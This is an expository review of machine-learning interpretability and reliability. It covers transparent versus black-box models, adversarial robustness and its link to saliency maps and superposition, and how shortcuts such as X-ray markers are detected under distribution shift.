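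Some interpretability researchers answer that a finding is good enough if it works in practice. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge practical successes, such as concepts taken from a chess program that helped grandmasters improve. But the argument for reliability depends on explanations revealing faults under untested conditions, and success on the prompts already tried gives limited reason to expect that.

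### Rudin's case for transparent models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, proposes using transparent models instead of explaining black boxes for decisions such as those about bail and medical treatment. Such a model's calculation is also its explanation. Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful, because it would equal the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user may not know which cases those are.

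An explanation can also match a model's outputs without showing how the model reached them. COMPAS is a commercial system that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of its scores, found that this model depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history, in which case the linear model would reproduce the scores without giving the reasons for them. Saliency maps can fail in a different way, by looking almost the same for unrelated labels. In one of Rudin's examples, the map showing why an image might contain a Siberian husky closely resembles the one showing why it might contain a flute.

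Simple models also reduce the risk of human error. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks have an independent 1 per cent chance of mistyping each one, about 73 per cent of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) contain at least one error. Rudin reports that three rules based on age and the number of past crimes predict reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS.

The argument that explanations must be wrong is weaker if faithfulness is a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg hold, because an approximate explanation may then be good enough for a particular purpose. A transparent model doesn't show everything either. Leblanc illustrates this with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that look very different when plotted but produce almost the same regression line. Someone who reads only the equation of the line cannot tell which dataset it came from, or whether a straight line was a sensible choice.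 Leblanc therefore recommends applying explanation methods to transparent models too.

### Whether transparency costs accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) states that accuracy and interpretability trade off exactly when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) treats interpretability as a constraint that limits the search to some of the possible models. The best model that meets the constraint cannot be more accurate than the best model overall. But a learning algorithm with limited data may fail to find the best model overall, and the constraint may stop it from fitting noise. Interpretability can therefore lower accuracy, raise it or leave it unchanged.

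Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why choosing an interpretable model should often sacrifice little accuracy. Many datasets have a large Rashomon set, which is a set of many different models that fit the data about equally well. This happens when outcomes are noisy, for example when two borrowers have identical records but only one repays. If there are many good models, and simple functions can approximate complicated ones, some of the good models are probably simple. Complex networks dominate in image recognition, where there is little noise because a picture of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin says that such networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems because they cannot.

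Some comparisons find that interpretable models perform only slightly worse than opaque ones. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque ensembles beat decision trees and rule lists by a small margin. The newest networks for tabular data are a harder test for interpretable models. Developers pretrain these tabular foundation models on many tables so that they can make predictions on a new table with little or no further training. *TabAbax* (2026) lists the results of 99 methods on the 51 datasets of the TabArena benchmark. The methods include the explainable boosting machine, which is a version of the additive model from the pneumonia study, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

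| Method | Rating, 38 classification datasets | Error above the best | Rating, 13 regression datasets | Error above the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine (transparent) | 1,268 | 23% | 1,105 | 17% |
| XGBoost (opaque) | 1,340 | 20% | 1,422 | 11% |
| LimiX-2 (foundation model) | 1,929 | 4% | 2,269 | 1% |

The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a lead of 400 points means winning about 91 per cent of the time. The percentages show how much of a method's error, on average, the best method on each dataset would remove. Against XGBoost, the transparent model loses about 60 per cent of comparisons in classification, which fits Rudin's view fairly well, and about 86 per cent in regression. Against LimiX-2, it loses about 98 per cent in classification. Complex networks have therefore made noticeable progress on tabular problems. Someone might still find a simple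 model that matches them, but until then developers can only use existing models.

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) makes a foundation model, TabICL, partly interpretable by replacing its last step with a weighted average of the labels of past cases, whose weights users can inspect. On 55 datasets, the modified model's accuracy was 82.88 per cent, within 0.2 per cent of the original. A lender could see which past borrowers had determined a prediction, but a neural network would still compute how similar the borrowers were.

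Finding a good transparent model can also take work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. In regression, explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for formulas usually did best. In classification, the ranking varied between datasets, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would do best. Methods that search for especially sparse models took much longer to train.

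### Whether people recognise bad reasons

A model may be transparent in principle and still too complicated to review. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves and heat maps of explainable boosting machines are often so irregular that experts cannot check them against what they know. Koike's alternative adds up a small number of smooth shapes, each with a single peak or valley. With 15 shapes, its typical error in predicting bicycle hire was 66, compared with 49 for an explainable boosting machine that included pairs of features. The difference was much smaller in predicting diabetes, with AUCs of 0.824 and 0.831 respectively. Making a model simple enough to review can therefore reduce its accuracy somewhat, even compared with a model that is already transparent.

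Post hoc explanations may lead reviewers to see good reasons where there are none. A saliency map of a handwritten digit looks convincing if it follows the strokes, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake maps from a network trained on random labels for legitimate ones.

The value of a review depends on how often reviewers are right. Suppose that 20 per cent of models are faulty, and that reviewers flag 60 per cent of the faulty models and 30 per cent of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, they flag 120 of the 200 faulty ones and miss 80. They also flag 240 of the 800 sound ones and pass 560. The chance that an unflagged model is faulty is

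P(faulty | unflagged) = (0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.08 / 0.64 = 12.5 per cent.

The review lowers the risk from 20 to 12.5 per cent, which is useful but far from a guarantee. Two thirds of the flagged models are sound.

If the explanations had nothing to do with the models, reviewers might flag 30 per cent of faulty and sound models alike, and 20 per cent of unflagged models would still be faulty. If faulty models happened to produce more reassuring explanations, so that reviewers flagged only 20 per cent of them, that share would rise to 22 per cent. A second reviewer with the original flagging rates could lower it from 12.5 to 7.5 per cent if the two made independent mistakes, but two people who look at the same misleading map will probably make the same mistake.

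Developers seldom know these rates, but they can measure them. The article in ACM Queue proposes treating explanation methods like a doctor's instruments. An X-ray can show a fracture and a heart monitor can show an irregular rhythm, but neither gives a general understanding of the patient's health. Researchers would likewise test whether an explanation method finds a specific fault before anyone relied on it for that purpose. One such fault is an image model detecting tennis rackets by looking for a person who might be holding one.

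### Whether developers can repair what reviewers find

Developers can reject a faulty model instead of repairing it, as the pneumonia researchers did with their neural networks. But in the example above, rejecting every flagged model would mean giving up 240 sound ones, so developers will usually want to try a repair first.

Removing the part of a model that seems to cause a problem may not fix it. Developers can delete a sensitive feature such as sex from a lending model, but Leblanc notes that other features may carry the same information in combinations that nobody has recognised. In a neural network, the remaining parts may compensate for a disabled one. Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which disabling a circuit suppressed a behaviour on the test set, but the result did not hold up when the data changed. A repair therefore needs testing under new conditions, as the original model did.

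Repairing the data is sometimes easier. From 2007, Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using repair tickets typed by dispatchers and cable records dating back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed version of the data, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent. But power engineers could understand the simpler models, and their comments helped the team correct the dataset and some false assumptions about how it had arisen. According to Rudin, these corrections improved performance significantly, so interpretability increased accuracy. The project had no comparison group, and a team with an opaque model might have found some of the same errors by inspecting the data directly. Developers can also use the corrected data to train a complex model.

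The result of the earlier calculation changes with the chance of a successful repair. Suppose developers try to repair all 360 flagged models, fix half of the 120 faulty ones, and introduce a fault into 5 per cent of the 240 sound ones. That leaves 80 missed faults, 60 failed repairs and 12 new faults, so 15.2 per cent of the 1,000 models are faulty, compared with 20 per cent before the review. Even if every repair succeeded and none introduced a fault, the 80 missed faults would leave 8 per cent of the models faulty.

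## Robustness to small and adversarial changes in the input

The asthma rule becomes dangerous when a hospital changes how it treats patients, but a model can also fail after a much smaller change. Researchers can make an otherwise accurate neural network misclassify a photograph with high confidence by altering each pixel by an amount too small to see. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The network must be responding to something in the photograph that people don't notice, so many researchers suspect that the same property makes networks both fragile and hard to interpret.

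### What adversarial robustness requires

A classifier f is adversarially robust at an input x with correct label y if

f(x + δ) = y for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest size allowed. Researchers mostly measure size with either the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single feature. If every pixel of a 10,000-pixel image changes by 0.01, the maximum norm is 0.01 and the Euclidean norm is 1.

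A model can be robust by one measure and fragile by another. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, note that the right set of changes to consider depends on the application. Limiting changes to a small size ε also excludes most natural ones, such as rain or a new camera.

To test a model, researchers attack it and record its adversarial accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that it still classifies correctly. A simple attack moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the loss:

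x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x).

Stronger attacks take many small steps and stay within the limit. A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is robust, since the definition covers every possible change and the attack tries only a few. For example, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested a defence called distillation, which trains a network a second time on its own outputs. On two of their three datasets, distillation made the gradients so small that the simple attack left the images unchanged. The network seemed robust, but adversarial examples made for other networks fooled it.

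The most successful defence in these studies is adversarial training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the examples as they are, whereas adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within the limit:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ],

where θ stands for the network's parameters. In practice, the algorithm attacks each batch of examples and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered inputs.

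### Why robustness can cost accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues prove that accuracy and robustness can conflict even with unlimited data. In their example, the label is +1 or −1, one strong feature equals the label 95 per cent of the time, and there are many weak features. If there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1, the sign of any one of them matches the label only about 51 per cent of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9 per cent of the time.

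A classifier that uses this mean is more accurate than one that uses the strong feature. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift the mean from 0.03 to −0.03, and the classifier is then wrong about 99.9 per cent of the time. The same attack hardly affects the strong feature, because its value is 1 or −1. Tsipras and colleagues show that, for this distribution, a classifier with an error rate of e on unaltered inputs has an accuracy of at most 19e under attack. A classifier that is 99 per cent accurate on unaltered inputs can be at most 19 per cent accurate under attack, and one that is 96 per cent accurate can be at most 76 per cent accurate.

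The theorem applies to a distribution constructed so that no classifier could be both very accurate and robust. Photographs may be different, since people recognise them accurately even after small changes. In experiments, adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered images when there were few training examples, especially for handwritten digits, and lowered it when there were many.

The example also suggests why robust models might be easier to explain. An attribution for the accurate classifier would list 10,000 equally weighted features, each almost meaningless alone, while an attribution for the robust classifier would list one feature that a person could check.

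### Alignment between the input and the gradient

The claim that making a model robust makes it easier to interpret is different from the claim that making it interpretable makes it robust. For linear models, the connection between robustness and saliency maps can be stated exactly.

Take a classifier that answers according to the sign of the score w·x. Its decision boundary consists of the points where w·x = 0. The shortest route from x to the boundary runs parallel to w, and a step of length t along it changes the score by t‖w‖. The score therefore reaches zero when

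t = |w·x| / ‖w‖.

If the classifier is right about x, this distance is the size of the smallest change that can make it wrong. The gradient of the score with respect to the input is w, so w is also the saliency map. The length of x's projection onto w is one measure of how well the map aligns with the input, and it equals the same distance, |w·x| / ‖w‖. This can be written as ‖x‖ · |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between x and w, so for a given input the classifier is most robust when its saliency map is parallel to the input.

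Let x = (3, 4), which has length 5. With w = (0.6, 0.8), the score is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 and ‖w‖ = 1, so the distance from x to the boundary is 5. The angle between x and w is zero, and an attacker can reach the boundary with the least change by moving x to (0, 0). With w = (0.8, −0.4), the score is 2.4 − 1.6 = 0.8 and ‖w‖ is about 0.894, so the distance is about 0.894. The angle is about 80 degrees, and the nearest boundary point is (2.2, 4.4).

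The equality holds when distance is Euclidean and the boundary passes through the origin. If an attacker can change each feature by up to ε, the smallest ε that reaches the boundary is |w·x| divided by the sum of the absolute weights, or about 3.6 and 0.67 in the two cases. In a neural network, the gradient varies with the input, so the result is only approximate.

A saliency map can align closely with the input and still be a poor explanation. A map that aligns perfectly with an image is a copy of the image, so a viewer can't tell from it which parts the model relies on more than their brightness would suggest.

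### Robust networks with clearer gradients

Ross and Doshi-Velez tried to improve robustness and interpretability together by penalising large gradients. Their training objective, a form of gradient regularisation, is

loss + λ · ‖gradient of the loss with respect to x‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. On three datasets of digits and letters, the resulting networks had clearer gradient maps and withstood adversarial examples made for other networks. They were much weaker against attacks aimed directly at them.

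When an attacker succeeded in getting a 0 or a 1 classified as another digit, however, the altered image often resembled that digit. Such an image barely counts as an adversarial example, because a person might also give the "wrong" answer. In a pilot study with 11 people, participants found the penalised network's mistakes more reasonable than those of other networks.

A year later, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training also produced gradients that matched the visible features of images much better. They reasoned that people ignore tiny changes to pixels, so a network trained to ignore them too has to rely on features more like the ones people use.

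Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, offer a geometric explanation. The gradient of the loss points from an image towards its adversarial version. If that version still looks like a natural image, the difference between the two tends to look like part of an object. They trained a separate network to generate natural-looking images and measured the distance from each adversarial example to the nearest image this network could approximately reproduce. Examples made for adversarially trained networks lay closer than those made for ordinary networks, and stronger adversarial training reduced the distance further.

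### Whether clearer gradients are more faithful

Clear maps can be misleading. For example, guided backpropagation produced the same maps after researchers had randomised the network. Kim and colleagues therefore tested whether the maps of robust networks were also more accurate. They replaced the pixels that a map ranked highest with a constant value, trained a new network on the altered images, and measured how much accuracy fell. The fall should be large if the ranking is good. They also repeated the test with the lowest-ranked pixels, where a good ranking should lead to only a small fall.

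On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, both scores generally improved with stronger adversarial training. The exception was the plain gradient of networks trained against Euclidean attacks, in the test that replaced the lowest-ranked pixels. The networks with better scores were usually less accurate on ordinary images.

This is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it may seem, because the test trains a new network each time and so measures how much information the highlighted pixels contain about the label. In Chen and colleagues' terms, a map could score well by being true to the data without being true to the model. If a network relied on the background of a photograph, a faithful map would highlight the background but might score badly.

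Noisy maps can also be faithful, because an ordinary network may really be sensitive to scattered pixels. Ross and Doshi-Velez warn that methods which smooth these maps may hide this sensitivity, which attackers can exploit. Adversarial training makes the map clearer by changing the network, so a hospital, for example, would learn little from the new map about the network it already uses.

### Whether interpretable models resist attacks

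An interpretable model is not necessarily robust. The classifier that averages 10,000 weak features is linear, and its rule can be stated in one sentence, yet an attacker can fool it almost every time. Some kinds of interpretability might still improve robustness by steering a model towards features that are hard to alter.

In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020) tested this by training networks to have interpretable gradients. They first used adversarial training to produce a robust network, then made a saliency map for each training image by averaging that network's gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image and removing small values. They then trained a new network on unaltered images, rewarding it for gradients that pointed in the same direction as these maps and penalising large ones.

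For comparison, they trained one network with only a penalty on large gradients and another using maps with shuffled pixels. The table gives accuracy in per cent. On a scale from 0 to 1, the attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.20 for MNIST's handwritten digits and up to 8/255 (about 0.03) for CIFAR-10.

| Training | Digits, unaltered | Digits, attacked | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked |
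|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.5 | 9.3 | 95.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial (source of the maps) | 99.4 | 73.0 | 90.3 | 25.4 |
| Penalty on large gradients only | 98.1 | 60.6 | 85.4 | 2.5 |
| Matched to the maps | 98.2 | 66.9 | 85.7 | 14.3 |
| Matched to shuffled maps | 97.3 | 54.4 | 85.7 | 1.9 |

On the digits, matching the maps raised adversarial accuracy by about 58 percentage points over ordinary training, but matching shuffled maps raised it by 45. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on an interpretable pattern and probably came from smaller gradients. On CIFAR-10, matching the maps raised accuracy by 14 points and matching shuffled maps raised it by only 2, so the pattern mattered much more.

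The useful patterns came from a network that was already robust, so the new network may have copied its robustness along with its gradients. Noack and colleagues reply that averaged maps from the robust network gave an adversarial accuracy of 14 per cent on CIFAR-10, while raw gradients from the same network gave 8 per cent, which suggests that clarity itself helps. But averaged maps from an ordinary network gave only 1.8 per cent, about the same as the shuffled maps. Noack and colleagues judged by eye which maps were more interpretable, and they did not present the method as a practical defence because it requires a network that is already robust.

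*Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer, 2025) avoided this problem by testing a model that was partly transparent by design. The model predicts how listeners would rate film music for eight emotional qualities, such as tension and tenderness. A neural network first scores seven musical properties, including melodiousness and dissonance, and a linear formula then turns these scores into emotion ratings. A person can check the formula but cannot easily follow how the network scores dissonance.

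Hoedt and colleagues compared this transparent model with two black boxes. One predicted emotions directly from the sound. The other had the same seven-number bottleneck, but its training didn't give the numbers any musical meaning. They also made an adversarially trained version of each black box, and trained every model ten times.

| Model | Average correlation with listeners' ratings, unaltered music |
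|---|---|
| Black box | 0.73 |
| Black box with bottleneck | 0.70 |
| Transparent bottleneck | 0.67 |
| Black box, adversarially trained | 0.67 |
| Black box with bottleneck, adversarially trained | 0.66 |

Before the attack, every model's average error was 0.10 or 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack increased the black boxes' errors the most. The transparent model's error grew much less, about as much as the adversarially trained models' errors, although it had not been trained on adversarial examples. The differences between the transparent model and the two black boxes were statistically significant, with t-values of 13.0 and 12.1.

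The black box with a bottleneck shows that the architecture alone doesn't explain the result, but the training data might. The black boxes were trained on data from a collection of 360 excerpts, while the transparent model was also trained on musicians' ratings of 5,000 excerpts. A fairer comparison would train a black box on equally rich additional data without interpretable labels. The significance test may also overstate the certainty, because its 359 degrees of freedom suggest that it counted 36 test excerpts in ten training runs as 360 independent cases. Hoedt and colleagues caution that they studied only one interpretable model and one task.

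### Superposition as a common cause

If fragility and poor interpretability have a common cause, removing it should improve both. The leading candidate is superposition, in which a layer of a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in the network's internal activity. A layer with 20 neurons has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other. If it stores 100 features, some must overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. The network can tolerate this interference as long as few features are active at once.

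Suppose that 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, and that signals below 0.2 have no effect. An ordinary input that fully activates three of them adds 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 to the target, which is too little to activate it. An attacker who activates all 100 at 0.1 each adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, which activates the target. Superposition would also make neurons hard to interpret, because each one would help represent many unrelated features.

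Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea on small artificial networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Such networks store more features when the features are rarely active, so Gorton and Lewis varied how often they were active to change the amount of superposition. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to attack, with a correlation of about 0.99 for one type of attack. Adversarial training also reduced superposition.

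Gorton and Lewis could not measure superposition directly in a real network, so they used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal activity as a few active features. In ResNet18, an image classifier, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of robust versions more accurately, which suggests that their features overlap less. A strong attack also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. But Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in a real network, so they couldn't test whether reducing it would make the network robust.

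Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same kind of artificial network to find out which features adversarial training removes. Of the 100 features, 30 were strong and 70 were weak features whose values were 30 times smaller. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four settings. At two of these settings, ordinary training dropped none. This matches the example from Tsipras and colleagues, in which a robust classifier must give up many weak but useful features.

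Elimadi's design made this result likely. The attacker could change an input by one tenth of the average input's length, and the strong features accounted for most of that length. In the setting where features were active least often, the allowed change comes to about 0.9, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2. The attack could therefore overwhelm any weak feature. Elimadi also limited the study to settings in which adversarial training consistently dropped more features than ordinary training.

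The main evidence against a simple link comes from real classifiers. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate how many features a layer effectively uses. They run a sparse autoencoder, calculate each feature's share pᵢ of the total activity, and compute

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one feature has 85 per cent of the activity and three others have 5 per cent each, F is about 1.8. The degree of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons, so for a layer with two neurons it would be 2 in the first case and about 0.9 in the second.

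Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition, although it should if superposition were the main cause of fragility. The effect depended on the task and the size of the network. The number of effective features as much as doubled with two classes, but fell by up to 60 per cent with ten. Larger networks tended to gain features and smaller ones to lose them. In ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their features while late layers gained up to four times as many. Their explanation is that a network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, whereas a network without spare capacity has to drop some.

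Differences between the two studies can partly reconcile these results. Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet18 on ImageNet, which has far more classes than CIFAR-10, and Bereska and colleagues would expect a harder task to force a network to drop features. The studies also used different measures, and both sets of estimates depend on the quality of the autoencoders. Still, a network can apparently become more robust while its superposition increases, so reducing superposition isn't necessary for robustness. The arrangement of the overlaps may matter more than their number. The artificial networks were less vulnerable when features came in opposite pairs, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict.

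### How much single neurons mix concepts

Late in 2026, several studies questioned whether superposition explains much of what makes networks hard to interpret. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary improvements to its architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in language models have one main function, counting positive and negative activity separately.

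In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reported a related result from Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They examined what each neuron adds to a language model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron, for example, is active for both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel, and in both cases it adds the name John. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that a model's calculations can be described as sparsely using neurons as using the features of sparse autoencoders.

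Neurons with clear meanings can still be too numerous to review. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) presents neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to describe. In one model, keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of each layer raised the loss by 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applies the same limit on the increase in loss to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token, or piece of text, fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as the models grew, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

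These findings weaken the case that superposition makes neurons hard to interpret, but they have less bearing on adversarial attacks. The superposition theory predicts little interference on ordinary inputs, because few features are active at once. An attacker looks for an unusual combination of features in which many small overlaps add up. A neuron that mixes concepts in 1 per cent of sampled cases might therefore do so far more often on adversarial inputs.

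## Changing environments and the detection of shortcuts

Most changes that a model encounters in use occur without an attacker. When a hospital buys a new scanner or a bank starts lending in another region, the new cases differ from the training data far more than an adversarial image differs from the original. Whether the model still works depends on what has changed and which patterns it uses.

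### Kinds of distribution shift

Let P(x, y) be the distribution of inputs and answers in the training data, and Q(x, y) their distribution when the model is used. We can write P(x, y) = P(x)P(y | x), where P(x) is how common each input is and P(y | x) is how likely each answer is for that input. Q can differ from P in several ways.

- *Input shift*, also called covariate shift, changes P(x) but leaves P(y | x) as it was. A hospital may start to see older patients, although any given X-ray still implies the same diagnosis.
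- *Subpopulation shift* changes the mix of groups. If P(x, y) = Σ P(g) · P(x, y | g), where g is a group, then the shares P(g) change and everything within each group stays the same. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, give the example of a diagnostic model that learns from X-rays of mostly white patients and then serves a country where 90 per cent of patients are Asian.
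- *Concept shift* changes P(y | x). The pneumonia project's hospital would have caused one by sending asthmatic patients home, because the same medical record would then have implied a higher risk.

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the correct label y in the training data but fails when conditions change. It is usually one part s of the input x, such as the background of a photograph. A model that relies on s depends on P(y | s), which can change even when P(y | x) does not.

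Suppose a model learns to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds using 1,000 photographs. There are 475 waterbirds on water, 475 landbirds on land, and 25 birds of each kind on the other background. A model that uses only the background classifies 950 of them correctly. On a new set with 250 photographs of each combination, it classifies only 500 correctly. The birds look the same, so P(y | x) has not changed, but the chance that a photograph of water contains a waterbird has fallen from 95 to 50 per cent.

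A shift doesn't reduce the accuracy of a model that relies on the background if the background still matches the bird equally often. For example, the model might move to a lake where 800 of 1,000 photographs show water, and 95 per cent of the birds on each background still match it. The inputs and the mix of groups have both changed, but the model still classifies 950 photographs correctly. A failure after a shift doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut. If ornithologists reclassify a species, which is a concept shift, a model that looks only at the birds will also make mistakes.

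Developers who know the groups can find the problem before conditions change. In the first set, the background model's average accuracy is 95 per cent, but it misclassifies every waterbird on land. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is therefore zero.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) attributes shortcuts partly to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to rely on patterns that are easy to fit when several patterns predict the answer. Ordinary test sets often do not reveal this reliance, as with the orange basketballs. The frequency of the pattern also matters. *Hide and Seek* (2026) varied the share of training images containing a coloured block, with one colour per class, from 0 to 100 per cent. As the share rose, the classifiers came to rely more on the block than on the actual content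 of the images.

### COVID-19 detection from chest X-rays

In 2020, many researchers reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many of these networks were trained on positive images from one source and negative images from another. The networks could therefore use any systematic difference between the sources as a shortcut.

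They built two such datasets. The first combined 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital, all negative, with 408 images that other researchers had gathered from scientific publications and websites, 312 of them positive. The second was meant to be fairer, as all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain. It had 96,270 negative images from one hospital and 1,596 positive ones from several.

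DeGrave and colleagues report that a network trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from that dataset but only 0.76 on the second. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the network lost (0.992 − 0.76) / (0.992 − 0.5), or about 47 per cent, of its advantage over guessing. The AUC of a network trained on the Spanish images fell further, from 0.995 on held-out images to 0.70 on the first dataset, so drawing all the images from one region had not solved the problem.

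The gap in performance could have come from a concept shift instead of a shortcut. Images in publications probably show visible signs of COVID-19, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the X-ray looks normal. DeGrave and colleagues therefore retrained the second network, counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of the disease. The AUC on the first dataset rose only from 0.70 to 0.74, less than the variation between training runs. Simpler models did not close the gap either.

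Next, they used saliency maps to look for the patterns that the networks relied on. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also arrows, the edges of the image, the outline of the heart and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. They also trained generative networks to turn negative X-rays into images that looked like positive ones, and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs in medically plausible ways, but also added or removed the letters and altered the image borders.

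To confirm that the letters mattered, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to almost 50 per cent. For the positive image, the log-odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37. Both changes were significantly larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised the prediction.

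The test on other hospitals' images had already shown that the networks were unreliable. The saliency maps suggested causes, which the researchers could then check by experiment. The maps could also reveal shortcuts that such a test would miss because they work at more than one hospital. If men are more likely than women to have the disease at both hospitals, a network that recognises a patient's sex will do well at both. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise sex in images from new hospitals. They concluded that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their models' performance, but they did not measure how much of the rest came from shortcuts that work across hospitals.

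The problem goes beyond COVID-19, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* warns that adding more data does not necessarily help.

### Suspected and unknown shortcuts

DeGrave and colleagues knew that their images came from different sources, so they had reason to suspect the letters and borders. An engineer who receives a finished model may not suspect any shortcut. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations would still help to detect one.

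They planted three shortcuts in the training data: a hospital's name tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. The models estimated bone age from X-rays of hands, graded arthritis from X-rays of knees, or identified dog breeds. Each shortcut appeared in only one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty. To check that a model f relied on the tag, they measured

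score = P( f(x with tag) = j | f(x) ≠ j ),

where j is the tagged class. This is the share of images from outside class j, according to the model, that it moves into class j when someone adds the tag. They called a model faulty if its score was above 0.85, and clean if it scored below 0.1 for every shortcut and class.

They then compared saliency maps using a measure of visual similarity that gives identical images a score of 1. Scores of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate similarity, and above 0.75 high similarity. The table gives the results for the tag on hand X-rays.

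| Comparison | Desirable score | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's map of a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | High | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Faulty and clean models' maps of an untagged image | Low | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Clean model's map of a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | Low | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The top row describes an engineer who already suspects the tag and looks at an image that contains it. All the methods do reasonably well here. The bottom row describes a false alarm, in which the map highlights the tag although the model ignores it. Guided backpropagation scores best in the top row and worst in the bottom row, which fits the earlier finding that its maps resemble the output of an edge detector. No method reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

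The middle row describes an engineer who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this engineer. That conclusion is debatable for two of the three methods in the table, because their scores of 0.37 and 0.35 mean that the faulty and clean models' maps looked fairly different. But the engineer has no clean model for comparison and would not know which differences indicate a fault.

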